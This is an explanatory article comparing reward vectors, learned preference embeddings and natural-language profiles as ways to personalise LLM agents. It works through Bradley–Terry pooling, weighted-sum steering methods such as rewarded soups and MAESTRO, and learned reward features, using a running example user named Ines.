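# Representing user preferences for AI agents: reward vectors, preference embeddings and natural-language profiles compared

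## What a preference representation is and what it has to do

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to carry out tasks such as answering questions, planning trips and editing files, and it calls other programs as it works. One agent usually serves many people, who don't all want the same things from it. For example, some prefer much longer answers than others. To treat them differently, the agent needs a stored description of what each person wants, in a form that can change what it does next. This description is called a preference representation. Researchers mostly build it in one of three forms: a list of weights over scored qualities, a learned list of numbers whose entries have no fixed meaning, or a description in ordinary language.

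A preference representation has to handle preferences that vary by topic. For example, a hypothetical user, Ines, wants short answers, except on medical questions, where she wants full detail. A friend would learn this rule within a week, but how easily an agent can store it depends a good deal on the form of the representation.

### The user-conditioned policy

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of such systems, start from an agent that has no information about its user. Its policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is

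π(a_t | s_t, h_t)

where s_t is the state of the environment at step t (the request, and whatever the tools have returned), h_t is the agent's internal state (retrieved memory, reasoning so far) and a_t is the action. An action may be a reply, a step in a plan or a call to a tool. Personalisation adds one term:

π(a_t | s_t, h_t, p_u)

Here p_u is the preference representation of user u, and the rule as a whole is a user-conditioned policy. The definition allows p_u to take any form, but p_u must affect the probabilities. If Ines and her neighbour send the same request but want different things, the probabilities have to differ. A file of facts about Ines that never changes the probabilities is not a preference representation, however detailed it is.

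The agent has to estimate p_u and keeps revising that estimate as long as the user works with it. Suppose Ines asks how long to boil an egg. The agent uses her request and its current estimate to write three paragraphs, and she deletes two of them. The agent adds the deletion to its data on her and revises its estimate, which shapes the next answer. Xu and colleagues describe this as a closed loop. One weakness is that the evidence depends on what the agent chose to show. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the general point that people cannot select a view they were never shown. If the agent decides early on that Ines prefers short answers, it may never show her the long answer about her blood pressure tablets that she would have preferred.

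### What people state and what they choose

Xu and colleagues sort preferences in two ways. The first separates explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour or context. The second separates behavioural preferences, which concern how a person communicates and reasons (tone, style of argument), from topical ones, which concern what she cares about in a given setting, such as her interests or her dislike of a particular airline. They say behavioural preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more. Ines doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because her preference about length is behavioural but changes with the topic.

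*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes explicit preferences as precise but sparse, because users are often reluctant to state them, cannot put them into words, or do not know they have them. Implicit signals are plentiful but noisy, redundant and inconsistent.

People's stated preferences can also differ from how they rate replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their preferences, then had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the rater's survey answers, which makes PRISM a natural test for personalised models. However, the 21 models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the data hold little evidence about preferences for length.

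The survey asked people how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model had done on those qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that these two sets of ratings mostly correlated closely with each other, but that both correlated only weakly with the survey answers. They say the design of the task, the particular models or the particular conversations may explain this. Even so, an agent that relies on what Ines says she values could represent her preferences differently from one that relies on her choices.

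### The three forms

Xu and colleagues name the three forms as reward vectors, preference embeddings and natural-language prompts.

A reward vector, w, lists how much weight a user gives to each quality of a response. The system gives each response a reward score for each quality, multiplies each score by the user's weight for that quality and adds up the results. Developers can name the qualities in advance (helpfulness, brevity), or a system can learn them from many users' choices, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes. A preference embedding, z, is also a list of numbers, but a neural network takes it as input, and its individual entries need not mean anything on their own. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces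 the standard example, a method for inferring z from a few of a user's choices. A natural-language profile is text, written by the user or a model, that goes into the prompt.

Xu and colleagues present all three representations as ways to hold explicit preferences, but their examples do not fit that description very well. Barreto and colleagues and Poddar and colleagues work from users' choices between responses, which Guan and colleagues would count as implicit evidence. *Drift* (2025), which Xu and colleagues give as an example of the prompt form, breaks a user's implicit preferences into a weighted combination of attributes, so it belongs nearer the reward vectors. It seems safer to read the three names as formats for p_u and treat the source of the evidence separately, since Ines may write a profile in English herself or a model may infer it from six months of her edits.

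Guan and colleagues also include systems missing from this list, which store a user's preferences in the language model's parameters, either by retraining a full copy of the model for each person or by adding a module with under 1% as many parameters as the model. The three listed forms have the advantage of being compact and separate from the model.

### Why one reward score cannot fit two people

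Most developers do not yet represent individuals at all when they train a model on human preferences. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

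P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward score of a response and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding a hundred points to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, the developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

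Suppose a question has a short answer A and a long answer B, and Ines always picks A while her neighbour always picks B. Let d = r(A) − r(B). The probability of seeing both choices is sigmoid(d) × sigmoid(−d), which is largest at d = 0. The best single reward model therefore gives the two answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of each, even though both people are perfectly consistent. Another thousand choices from each of them would not change d. If each person has a separate score, d can be large and positive for Ines and large and negative for her neighbour, and the model predicts both almost perfectly. Poddar and colleagues motivate their method with the same conflict between detailed and concise answers.

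An uneven split is hardly better. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators like direct responses and 40% like careful caveats. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would score directness about 0.4 points higher, and a language model trained on that score would become more direct with everyone. The same 0.4 would result if every annotator chose directness six times in ten. Pooled data cannot distinguish these two populations, though only the first would benefit from personalisation. Telling them apart requires a record of who made which choice. Barreto and colleagues observe that an anonymous ID for each rater is enough, so developers need to do little extra in practice.

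Barreto and colleagues illustrate the loss with a game in which a player picks one of two responses before learning which user will receive it. If 51% of users always prefer the first response and 49% always prefer the second, the player does best by always choosing the first, which satisfies 51% of users. Mixing the responses in proportion to their popularity would leave everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A player who learns the user's identity before choosing can satisfy all of them. More generally, let q be the probability that a given user prefers the first response. The informed player's expected success rate is the average of max(q, 1 − q) over users. The uninformed player's is max(average q, 1 − average q), which is never higher and is equal only when all users lean the same way.

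That last condition gives the best argument against personalising at all. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree, a model that can tell them apart can do no better than one that can't, and generally needs more training examples to do as well. Gârbacea objects that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. How much this matters for a real population depends on how much its members differ in stable ways, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't measure.

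When users' preferences differ, a simple change to the formula can make the reward depend on the user. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the reward as r(x, y, u), a function of the prompt, the response and the user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but gives each type of person a separate reward function r_i. Adding u to the formula doesn't specify how to describe the user to the model, and reward vectors, preference embeddings and natural-language profiles are competing ways to do that.

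### Judging responses and producing them

A representation can go into the reward model, which then judges responses as this user would, or into the policy, which then produces responses for this user. Guan et al. and Xie et al. both make this distinction. Poddar et al. do both, first learning a reward that depends on z and then training a policy that takes z as input.

Where p_u is used matters because each place provides a different kind of evidence. In a reward model, p_u can be tested cleanly by holding back some of the user's choices and asking the model to predict them. This gives pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs for which the model picks the response the user preferred. Guessing gives 50%. But a reward model doesn't write responses, so its scores affect what the user sees only if the developer trains a policy on them, generates several candidate responses and keeps the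 best, or uses the scores to steer a language model's text word by word. Xie and colleagues warn that this last method can add a good deal of computation to every reply.

Within the policy, adding a profile to the prompt changes the next answer immediately, without any training. The effect is harder to test, because there may be no record of how Ines would have judged a new answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn that people easily mistake responsiveness for fidelity in such systems. A change in the profile may only push the answer towards a caricature of the user. They recommend comparing the answers with and without the profile against the same independent evidence of what people want.

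Systems usually feed numerical preference representations to reward models and put textual ones in prompts, but other combinations are possible. Xu and colleagues cite work that conditions a reward model on a written summary of the user, and Poddar and colleagues feed an embedding to a policy. An experiment that compares an embedding in a reward model with a profile in a prompt changes both the representation and how it is used, so any difference in results is hard to attribute to either.

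### Four yardsticks

Expressiveness is the range of preferences that a form can hold. A form has to capture both differences between people and how one person's wishes depend on the situation. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes profiles from preferences. A profile exists before the query and stays the same across all of a user's queries, whereas a preference belongs to one query and may vary from one to the next. In those terms p_u is a profile, and the agent has to work out the preference from p_u and the query together. Ines is not unusual in this respect. Gârbacea notes that the same user may want different responses when exploring a topic casually and when making a critical decision.

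Suppose that one in ten of Ines's questions is medical, that she always follows her rule, and that the system stores her taste in length as a single number. The best fit gives short answers a lead of about 2.2 points, which predicts that she will choose the short answer 90% of the time, whether or not the question is medical. The system's pairwise accuracy is 90%, but it is wrong on every medical question. Ines's preferences on medical questions conflict with her preferences elsewhere, just as hers conflicted with her neighbour's, and the average accuracy doesn't show this.

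A preference representation requires effort from the user, who must make choices or write about her preferences before it is useful. Systems that aim at few-shot adaptation try to need only a handful of examples, while the rest of the system stays fixed. A representation also places demands on the developer, which Xu and colleagues list as storage, latency and computation. Reducing one of these demands can increase another, since a form that needs no training may lengthen every prompt.

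A representation is interpretable if a person can read p_u, tell from it how the agent will behave, and change that behaviour predictably by editing it. Readable words or labels are not enough. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a learned component may predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group, and they give the same warning about natural-language profiles. For example, Ines's profile may include "values directness", which is easy to read but may have little to do with why the agent's predictions succeed.

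An agent is consistent if it follows the same user's preferences across repeated runs, long sessions and different tasks, and behaves differently for users who want different things. Xu and colleagues call for evaluations that measure consistency within a user separately from differentiation between users. An agent can easily achieve the first alone by ignoring p_u altogether, or the second alone by overreacting to every profile. Ines should get the short answer about eggs both this week and next month, and the long one about her tablets each time she asks, while her neighbour should keep getting his three pages about eggs.

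## The case for weights over named qualities

### The weighted sum

A reward vector over named qualities is the easiest of the three forms to write down. With k named qualities, a response y to a prompt x has k reward scores, r(x, y), and its value to a user with weights w is

w · r(x, y) = w_1 r_1(x, y) + w_2 r_2(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)

The weighted sum of a response's reward scores, w · r, replaces the single reward score in the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance that the user prefers A to B is sigmoid(w · (r(x, A) − r(x, B))). All users share the same reward scores r and differ only in their weights w.

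Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, use two qualities, helpfulness and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 100. They allow negative weights, so a user can penalise verbosity. Suppose that Ines has the weights (0.8, −0.6), that her neighbour has (1, 0), and that both ask how long to boil an egg. With invented scores for three possible answers, the sums are:

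| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Value to Ines | Value to her neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 60 | 10 | 42 | 60 |
| One paragraph | 75 | 40 | 36 | 75 |
| Three pages | 85 | 90 | 14 | 85 |

Ines gets one line, her neighbour gets three pages, and a user with the weights (0.95, −0.31) would get the paragraph. The choice depends on how many points of helpfulness a user would give up to avoid one point of verbosity. Users below 0.2 get the three pages, those between 0.2 and 0.5 get the paragraph, and those above 0.5 get the single line. Ines would give up 0.75 points.

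A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores. If verbosity were scored from 0 to 10 instead, the same weight of −0.6 would take about 5 points off the long answer rather than 54, and Ines would get the three-page answer.

The scores also depend on the ratings used to train the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model with ten outputs on two collections of responses, one rated by human annotators and the other by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Their verbosity score comes from the human ratings, but their helpfulness score averages four of the qualities that GPT-4 rated. When Ines puts a weight on "helpfulness", she is mostly weighting a prediction of GPT-4's ratings.

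### Making a model obey the weights

Developers usually train a language model further so that it writes answers that score highly under a given w. Much of the research on reward vectors is about doing this without a separate model for every user.

The direct method fixes one weight vector w, uses w · r as the reward and trains a copy of the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Each different w needs another copy. If the weights are non-negative, sum to one and move in steps of 0.1, covering every combination takes 11 copies for two qualities, 66 for three and 286 for four. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) add in *Rewarded soups* that a coarse grid may not be enough, because a small change in preferences can change the best model considerably.

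Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, make each copy cheaper. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on recorded choices without reinforcement learning. Let g(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)), where π_0 is the original model, π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. In DPO, g acts as the model's own reward score. Now suppose there are two qualities, helpfulness and safety, with weights w_h and w_s, a record of which answers people found more helpful, and a reward model s for safety. The multi-objective version fits

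P(A more helpful than B) = sigmoid( [g(A) − g(B) − w_s (s(A) − s(B))] / w_h )

If the model is right for this user, g equals the weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, plus a constant. Subtracting the safety term and dividing by w_h therefore leaves the difference in helpfulness, which is what the recorded choices reveal. For example, if A is two points more helpful and two points less safe than B, their totals are equal when the weights are equal, and training doesn't change their relative odds.

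Zhou and colleagues report that their method took 4.0 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) per model on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On long answers to questions, it took 9.4 hours compared with 34.0. Its trade-offs between qualities were about as good as those from reinforcement learning or better, though only automatic evaluators judged them. The method still needs a separate model for each set of weights w.

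Rame and colleagues avoid most of the copies by training one specialist model per quality, all from the same starting model. They then average the specialists' parameters, the numbers inside the network, in proportion to the user's weights:

θ(w) = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2 + … + w_k θ_k

It's surprising that averaging parameters works, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters and the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. Rame and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' shared starting point, which keeps their parameters close together. On tasks from summarising text to simulated walking, they find that the averaged model earns at least the average of the specialists' rewards on every quality. This doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch.

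The researchers tested summaries by LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, using one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the trade-offs from averaging two specialist models with those from a series of separately trained models, measuring how far each set fell short of an ideal point. Averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, where lower is better. The results were close, and averaging required far less training. The proof that some average is optimal for each user assumes that the averages trace out the best available trade-offs and that the user's own reward is a weighted sum of the same qualities.

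### Putting the weights in the prompt

With averaging, the developer still has to store k models and compute a new blend for each w. Directional Preference Alignment, Wang and colleagues' method, uses a single model that takes w in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. An earlier method, SteerLM, put target scores there instead, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Wang and colleagues object that there may be no answer with those scores, since a helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* needs more than a few words. Weights avoid this problem because some answer always has the highest weighted sum.

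They treat each user as a direction, a weight vector of length one. During training they sampled directions evenly by angle between (1, 0), which gives verbosity no weight, and roughly (0.71, −0.71), which penalises verbosity as heavily as it rewards helpfulness. They never rewarded verbosity, since training for helpfulness already tends to lengthen answers. In each round after the first, they drew five directions per prompt, had the model write 16 answers for each direction, and kept the answer with the highest weighted sum. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept answers, with the direction written into the prompt. They ran four rounds on Mistral-7B, another small open model, each taking about 60 GPU hours.

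On 2,000 held-out prompts and ten directions, the resulting model beat SteerLM and an ordinary DPO model on both qualities at once, and each round improved on the one before. However, these scores came from the same reward model that chose the training answers. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test with 805 prompts, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo differ in which answers they rate highly. The model seems to have learned to follow the weights, but the gain in quality is much less certain.

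In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) also put the weights in the prompt, as a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each quality. They study which weights the model should train on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, but they found that no single distribution worked in every case. Of the three they tried, the one that favoured balanced weights was the best for trading harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

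An average over training weights can also hide a neglected group. If a change in the model raises the reward by 0.1 for 90% of weightings and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.08. Training therefore reinforces the change, even if the 10% were already the worst served.

Their method, MAESTRO, sets up a contest between the model and an adversary:

max over the model, min over α, of the average of w · J(w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

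J(w) is the list of average reward scores the model earns when its prompt contains w. A Dirichlet distribution generates weights that are positive and sum to one, and α controls where they cluster. At each step, the adversary adjusts α to favour weights on which the current model performs badly, and the model then trains on weights from the new distribution. Because the adversary keeps a spread of weights instead of the single worst case, its target doesn't change abruptly as the model improves.

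Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B against several other methods, including rewarded soups and its variant Bone Soups, which averages models trained on mixtures of the qualities. The table shows how much training each method needed for the harmless–helpful pair, then its weighted reward at the weights where it performed worst (higher is better).

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
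|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |

Training a separate model for each of 11 weightings took 101.94 GPU hours. MAESTRO clearly led on the first two pairs of qualities, which conflict. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two answers the same way only 26% of the time. The reward models for summaries agreed about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores, so there was little trade-off for any method to manage. On summaries, MAESTRO had no advantage on worst-served weights and came third on average weighted reward.

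Two further checks suggest that what the model learned isn't specific to the reward models used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead on the harmless–helpful pair when different reward models rescored the answers. A model trained on one pair of qualities also followed weights on the other pair, and its range of behaviour was four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. However, both pairs include helpfulness. The base model also dates from 2023, and a newer one might follow "80% harmless" better without special training.

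### Graded, auditable and small

Advocates of reward vectors value graded control most. Ines can ask for a little less verbosity by changing one number, whereas "a bit shorter, please" doesn't specify how much shorter. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals; with equal weights, it adds a reminder about licences and local laws; and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. However, Lee and colleagues also cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs, so one small change to a weight may have no effect and the next may have a large one.

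Reward vectors are also easy to audit. Anyone can check why Ines got one line about her egg instead of a paragraph: under her weights, the paragraph gained 12 more points than the line for helpfulness but lost 18 more for verbosity. Rame and colleagues similarly argue that standard training leaves the trade-offs to engineers, who settle them in advance, while weights chosen after training can be set by users and inspected by others. The vector is also small, with only two numbers for Ines.

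Auditing the weights shows how the system trades its scores against each other, but someone has to check separately that each score measures the quality it is named after. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness reward model had rewarded such refusals during training on one of the datasets, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. The humour score came from a classifier that in practice favoured short, casual replies, so a user who read "50% humour" in her settings could be surprised by how brief the replies were.

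### The balanced answer that never wins

Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for accuracy and warmth. A reasonable person might prefer the third as a compromise, since neither of the others beats it on both qualities. Its weighted sum is 0.4(w_1 + w_2). If neither weight is negative, this is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, while the weighted sum of one of the other answers equals the larger weight. The compromise therefore always loses unless both weights are zero, in which case all three answers tie.

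A weighted sum can select the compromise only if both of the user's weights are negative. With weights of (−1, −1), the three sums are −1, −1 and −0.8, so the compromise wins because it has the least total accuracy and warmth. That doesn't help a user who wants some of each. Valuing each answer by its lower score would suit that user, since it gives 0, 0 and 0.4, but that rule isn't a weighted sum.

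Lee and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums reach only part of the Pareto front, the set of results that can't improve on one quality without losing on another, but add that the problem goes away if the system can mix its behaviours freely. Tossing a coin between an accurate answer with no warmth and a warm answer with no accuracy gives an average score of 0.5 on each quality, which beats the compromise answer on both. That is a good defence if the user cares about averages over hundreds of requests. But a person who asks once, for example about a frightening diagnosis, gets only one of those two answers.

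The failure also depends on how the developer scales the scores. Taking the square root of every score leaves the extremes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but moves the compromise to about (0.63, 0.63), and equal weights now select it. Developers can therefore repair particular cases by rescaling, but someone has to decide how much the first bit of warmth should count compared with the last, and a decision made for everyone may not suit Ines. Zhou and colleagues list the linear assumption among their method's limitations.

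### One vector for different topics

Ines wants short answers except on medical questions. The three-page answer about eggs scores 25 points higher on helpfulness and 80 higher on verbosity than the one-line answer, so its net value to her, relative to the short one, is 0.8 × 25 − 0.6 × 80 = −28. If a long and a short answer about her blood pressure tablets differ by the same amounts, the result is again −28, and she gets the short one. No other weights would help, because 25w_1 + 80w_2 can't be both negative for eggs and positive for tablets.

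The reward scores may also depend on the topic, though. If the reward model gave the long medical answer a lead of 70 points in helpfulness, the sum would be 56 − 48 = 8, and Ines would get the detail she wants with the same two weights. But all users share the reward model, so a single vector can adapt to the topic only as the shared scores do. Another user with the same weights who finds medical detail alarming would also get the long answer.

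One reply is to let the weights change with the prompt. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network, the adapter, to output weights for each prompt. They take answers that people preferred in existing data, score each one on every quality, and turn its scores into weights that sum to one, with higher scores receiving more weight. The adapter learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

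Liu and colleagues compared the adapter's weights with equal weights for every prompt on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The adapter's weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a harder test. The paper's theorem on the advantage of adaptive weights is weaker evidence than these experiments, because as stated it gives only lower bounds on how far each method falls short, and a lower bound can shrink with more data even if the shortfall itself doesn't.

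When the chosen answer scores highly on honesty, the adapter learns to put more weight on honesty, even if the rejected answer was just as honest and honesty can't explain the choice. A more important weakness for Ines is that the adapter's weights don't depend on who is asking. It might learn that medical questions call for detail, but it would apply the same weights to her, her neighbour and the user who finds detail alarming. The adapter shows that varying weights by topic can improve answers on average, but Ines needs weights that depend on both the topic and the person, which take more numbers and more evidence to fit.

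### Weights that nobody has to state

Few people could say whether they value helpfulness at 0.8 or 0.7. Liu and colleagues ask how a user should balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before asking about a sensitive political topic, and it's hard to see how anyone would answer in numbers. Rame and colleagues avoid this problem by trying several blends on sample prompts and keeping the one that scores best for the user. *Drift* works out the weights from a few dozen of the user's past choices.

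The method first needs scores for many qualities, and it gets them without training any reward models. A small language model calculates how probable a response is after the prompt "You are an AI assistant", and again after "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score for "emotional" is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

r_i(x, y) = log π(y | x, s_i) − log π(y | x, s_0)

where s_0 is the plain prompt and s_i the prompt with the cue. A response that becomes more likely under the cue counts as more emotional. Adding a quality to the list takes only a new phrase.

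*Drift* then chooses the weight vector of length one that gives the user's chosen responses the largest total lead over the rejected ones. For each quality, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, adds up the differences over all the user's choices, and then scales the list of totals to length one. If the totals are +8 for "concise" and −6 for "emotional", the weights are (0.8, −0.6). To write for the user, the system uses the weighted effects of the cues to adjust how likely the large model is to choose each possible next word, without changing the model's parameters.

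The simplicity has drawbacks. The sum treats each quality separately, so if "concise" and "direct" rise and fall together, the same choices count in full toward both. A quality can also easily get a large weight by luck. The experiments start from 41 candidate qualities and keep the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative. Suppose none of the 41 mattered to a user and each was equally likely to point either way in any one choice. After ten choices, about one of the 41 would still point the same way at least nine times, and the experiments' rule would tend to keep it.

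*Drift* gives as its headline result 70% pairwise accuracy after 50 examples, better than an ordinary reward model trained on 500. The result is for one user in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people. But the paper's PRISM experiments use between 10 and 40 training examples per user, so the figure is best read as an illustration. Those experiments cover six people, chosen because each had more than 50 usable pairs, while the average PRISM user has fewer than 20. Most of the other tests use synthetic personas whose choices are made by GPT-4, which may well be more consistent than a person. The method answers the objection that users must state their weights, but it has been tested on very few real people.

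### How many qualities are enough

Most experiments on steering a model use very few qualities. Wang and colleagues train on two, Lee and colleagues on up to three, and Rame and colleagues average at most four specialist models for their language assistant. We can't tell from these results how many qualities a varied population needs.

The weights can't express a preference about a quality that has no score. Suppose two flight itineraries have equal scores for price, speed and clarity, but one uses the airline that Ines refuses to fly. The difference w · (r(A) − r(B)) is zero whatever her weights are, so the model predicts a 50% chance that she will choose each. Someone has to add a score for the airline. *Drift* recommends trying as many qualities as possible, since a larger pool is more likely to contain the few that matter to a given user, and its cues make each quality easy to add.

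However, longer lists weaken the other arguments for named weights. Ines can check two weights at a glance, but 41 overlapping ones are much harder to check, and each extra weight has to be estimated from the same small set of choices. Training a specialist for each quality also takes a lot of compute well before the list reaches 41. A short list of named qualities seems best suited to products where most disagreements are about a few known qualities, such as length or caution. For other products, developers can instead learn the axes from many users' choices, but those axes won't have names.

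## The case for weights over learned reward features

### Scores that nobody has to name

If enough people avoid particular airlines, as Ines does, their choices follow a pattern that price and speed don't explain. Training can produce a score that explains this pattern without anyone having to name it. Barreto and colleagues call these learned scores reward features.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the model in its plainest form:

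r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · w_u

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from the prompt and response. The model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. Eldagla and colleagues use 4,096 numbers, so V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a reward direction, which combines the 4,096 numbers into a single score. Multiplying e by V gives the response's K reward features, φ(x, y), and w_u holds the user's weight on each. All users share V and differ only in w_u.

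In the same formula, V · w_u is a list of 4,096 numbers, specific to Ines, that can score any response directly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate reward model for each simulated user needed over 500 comparisons from that user to reach full performance. If K is 8, the system has to fit just eight numbers to Ines, but it can then represent her tastes only as a combination of the eight directions in V.

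*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from recommender systems, which fill in a mostly empty table of users and films by assuming that each user's row is a mixture of a few shared rows. A table of users and responses would need a column for every possible text. Computing the features from an embedding avoids this, because even a new response has an embedding.

Learned features could also handle Ines's rule about medical questions. A feature depends on the prompt as well as the response, so one column of V might measure length on medical questions and another might measure length on all other questions. Ines would have a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second, while the user who finds medical detail alarming would have negative weights on both. A feature could even reward a balance of accuracy and warmth, which a weighted sum of separate accuracy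 and warmth scores can't. But training favors such features only if the users in the data differ in these ways. With a frozen embedding, a weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers must also be able to pick out the distinction.

### Fitting the features, then the user

Training needs many users' choices, each labelled with an anonymous ID. It searches for the V and the weight vectors that together make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the total over all users and choices of

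−log sigmoid( w_u · (φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)) )

When the model predicts one of Ines's choices badly, training adjusts both her weights and the features. Her weights affect only the predictions about her, but the features affect predictions about everyone, so the features tend to capture distinctions that help predict many people's choices.

Fitting the reward features and user weights together is harder than fitting either alone, because they are multiplied. With one feature, a direction of 2 and a weight of 3 give the same product as −2 and −3, but the path between these two solutions passes through worse ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from random starting points gave erratic results. They instead get a starting point by applying singular value decomposition to a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. This finds the few row and column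 patterns that best reproduce the table. The method works only if several users judge the same pairs.

Once training ends, the developer freezes V, and few-shot adaptation fits only w_u. This is ordinary logistic regression on K numbers per choice, so the fit can't get stuck in a suboptimal local optimum. Suppose Ines judges four pairs of responses. The responses in each pair differ by one point on the same feature and are equal on the rest, and she picks the lower-scoring one three times. The best weight for that feature satisfies sigmoid(−w) = 0.75, so w is about −1.1. If she picks the lower-scoring response all four times, no finite weight is best, because a more negative weight always fits better.

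The weights have to be constrained, especially since a user who has made no more choices than there are features can usually be fitted perfectly even if she chose at random. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. With the penalty, Ines's best weights are all zero before she has chosen anything, so the model predicts a 50% chance for every response. An ordinary reward model would do better. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by pulling each user's weights towards a shared set.

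It also helps to ask good questions. If Ines has answered five questions about one feature and none about another, a sixth about the first would add little. Shenfeld and colleagues measure how much a question could reveal as

max over plausible w of | w · d − ŵ · d |

where d is the difference between the two responses' features, ŵ is the current estimate of the user's weights, and the plausible w are those that her answers so far haven't ruled out. The system looks for the d with the largest value, then generates two responses that differ in roughly that way. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen like this worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

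*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for fitting each user's weights in isolation and for keeping a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. The first objection seems right, since knowing how most people's weights are distributed should help a good deal when someone has made only four choices. The second is only half right about Shenfeld and colleagues, who track uncertainty to choose questions but ignore it when scoring responses.

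### Three versions and their tests

Three groups published this model within weeks of each other in spring 2025. The groups differ mainly in how much of the network they train and which weights they allow.

| Version | What training changes | Number of features | Allowed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | A language model with 2 billion parameters | 32 in the main comparison | Positive or negative |
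| Bose and colleagues | Only V, on top of a frozen embedding | Between 2 and 50, chosen on held-out data | Non-negative, summing to one |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A language model with 0.5 billion parameters | 6 or 8 | Positive or negative, with a penalty on size |

Barreto and colleagues tested their version on simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users. The model was trained on about 61,000 pairs of responses and the users' choices, but was never given the 13 properties. After ten examples from each of 500 new users, it predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time.

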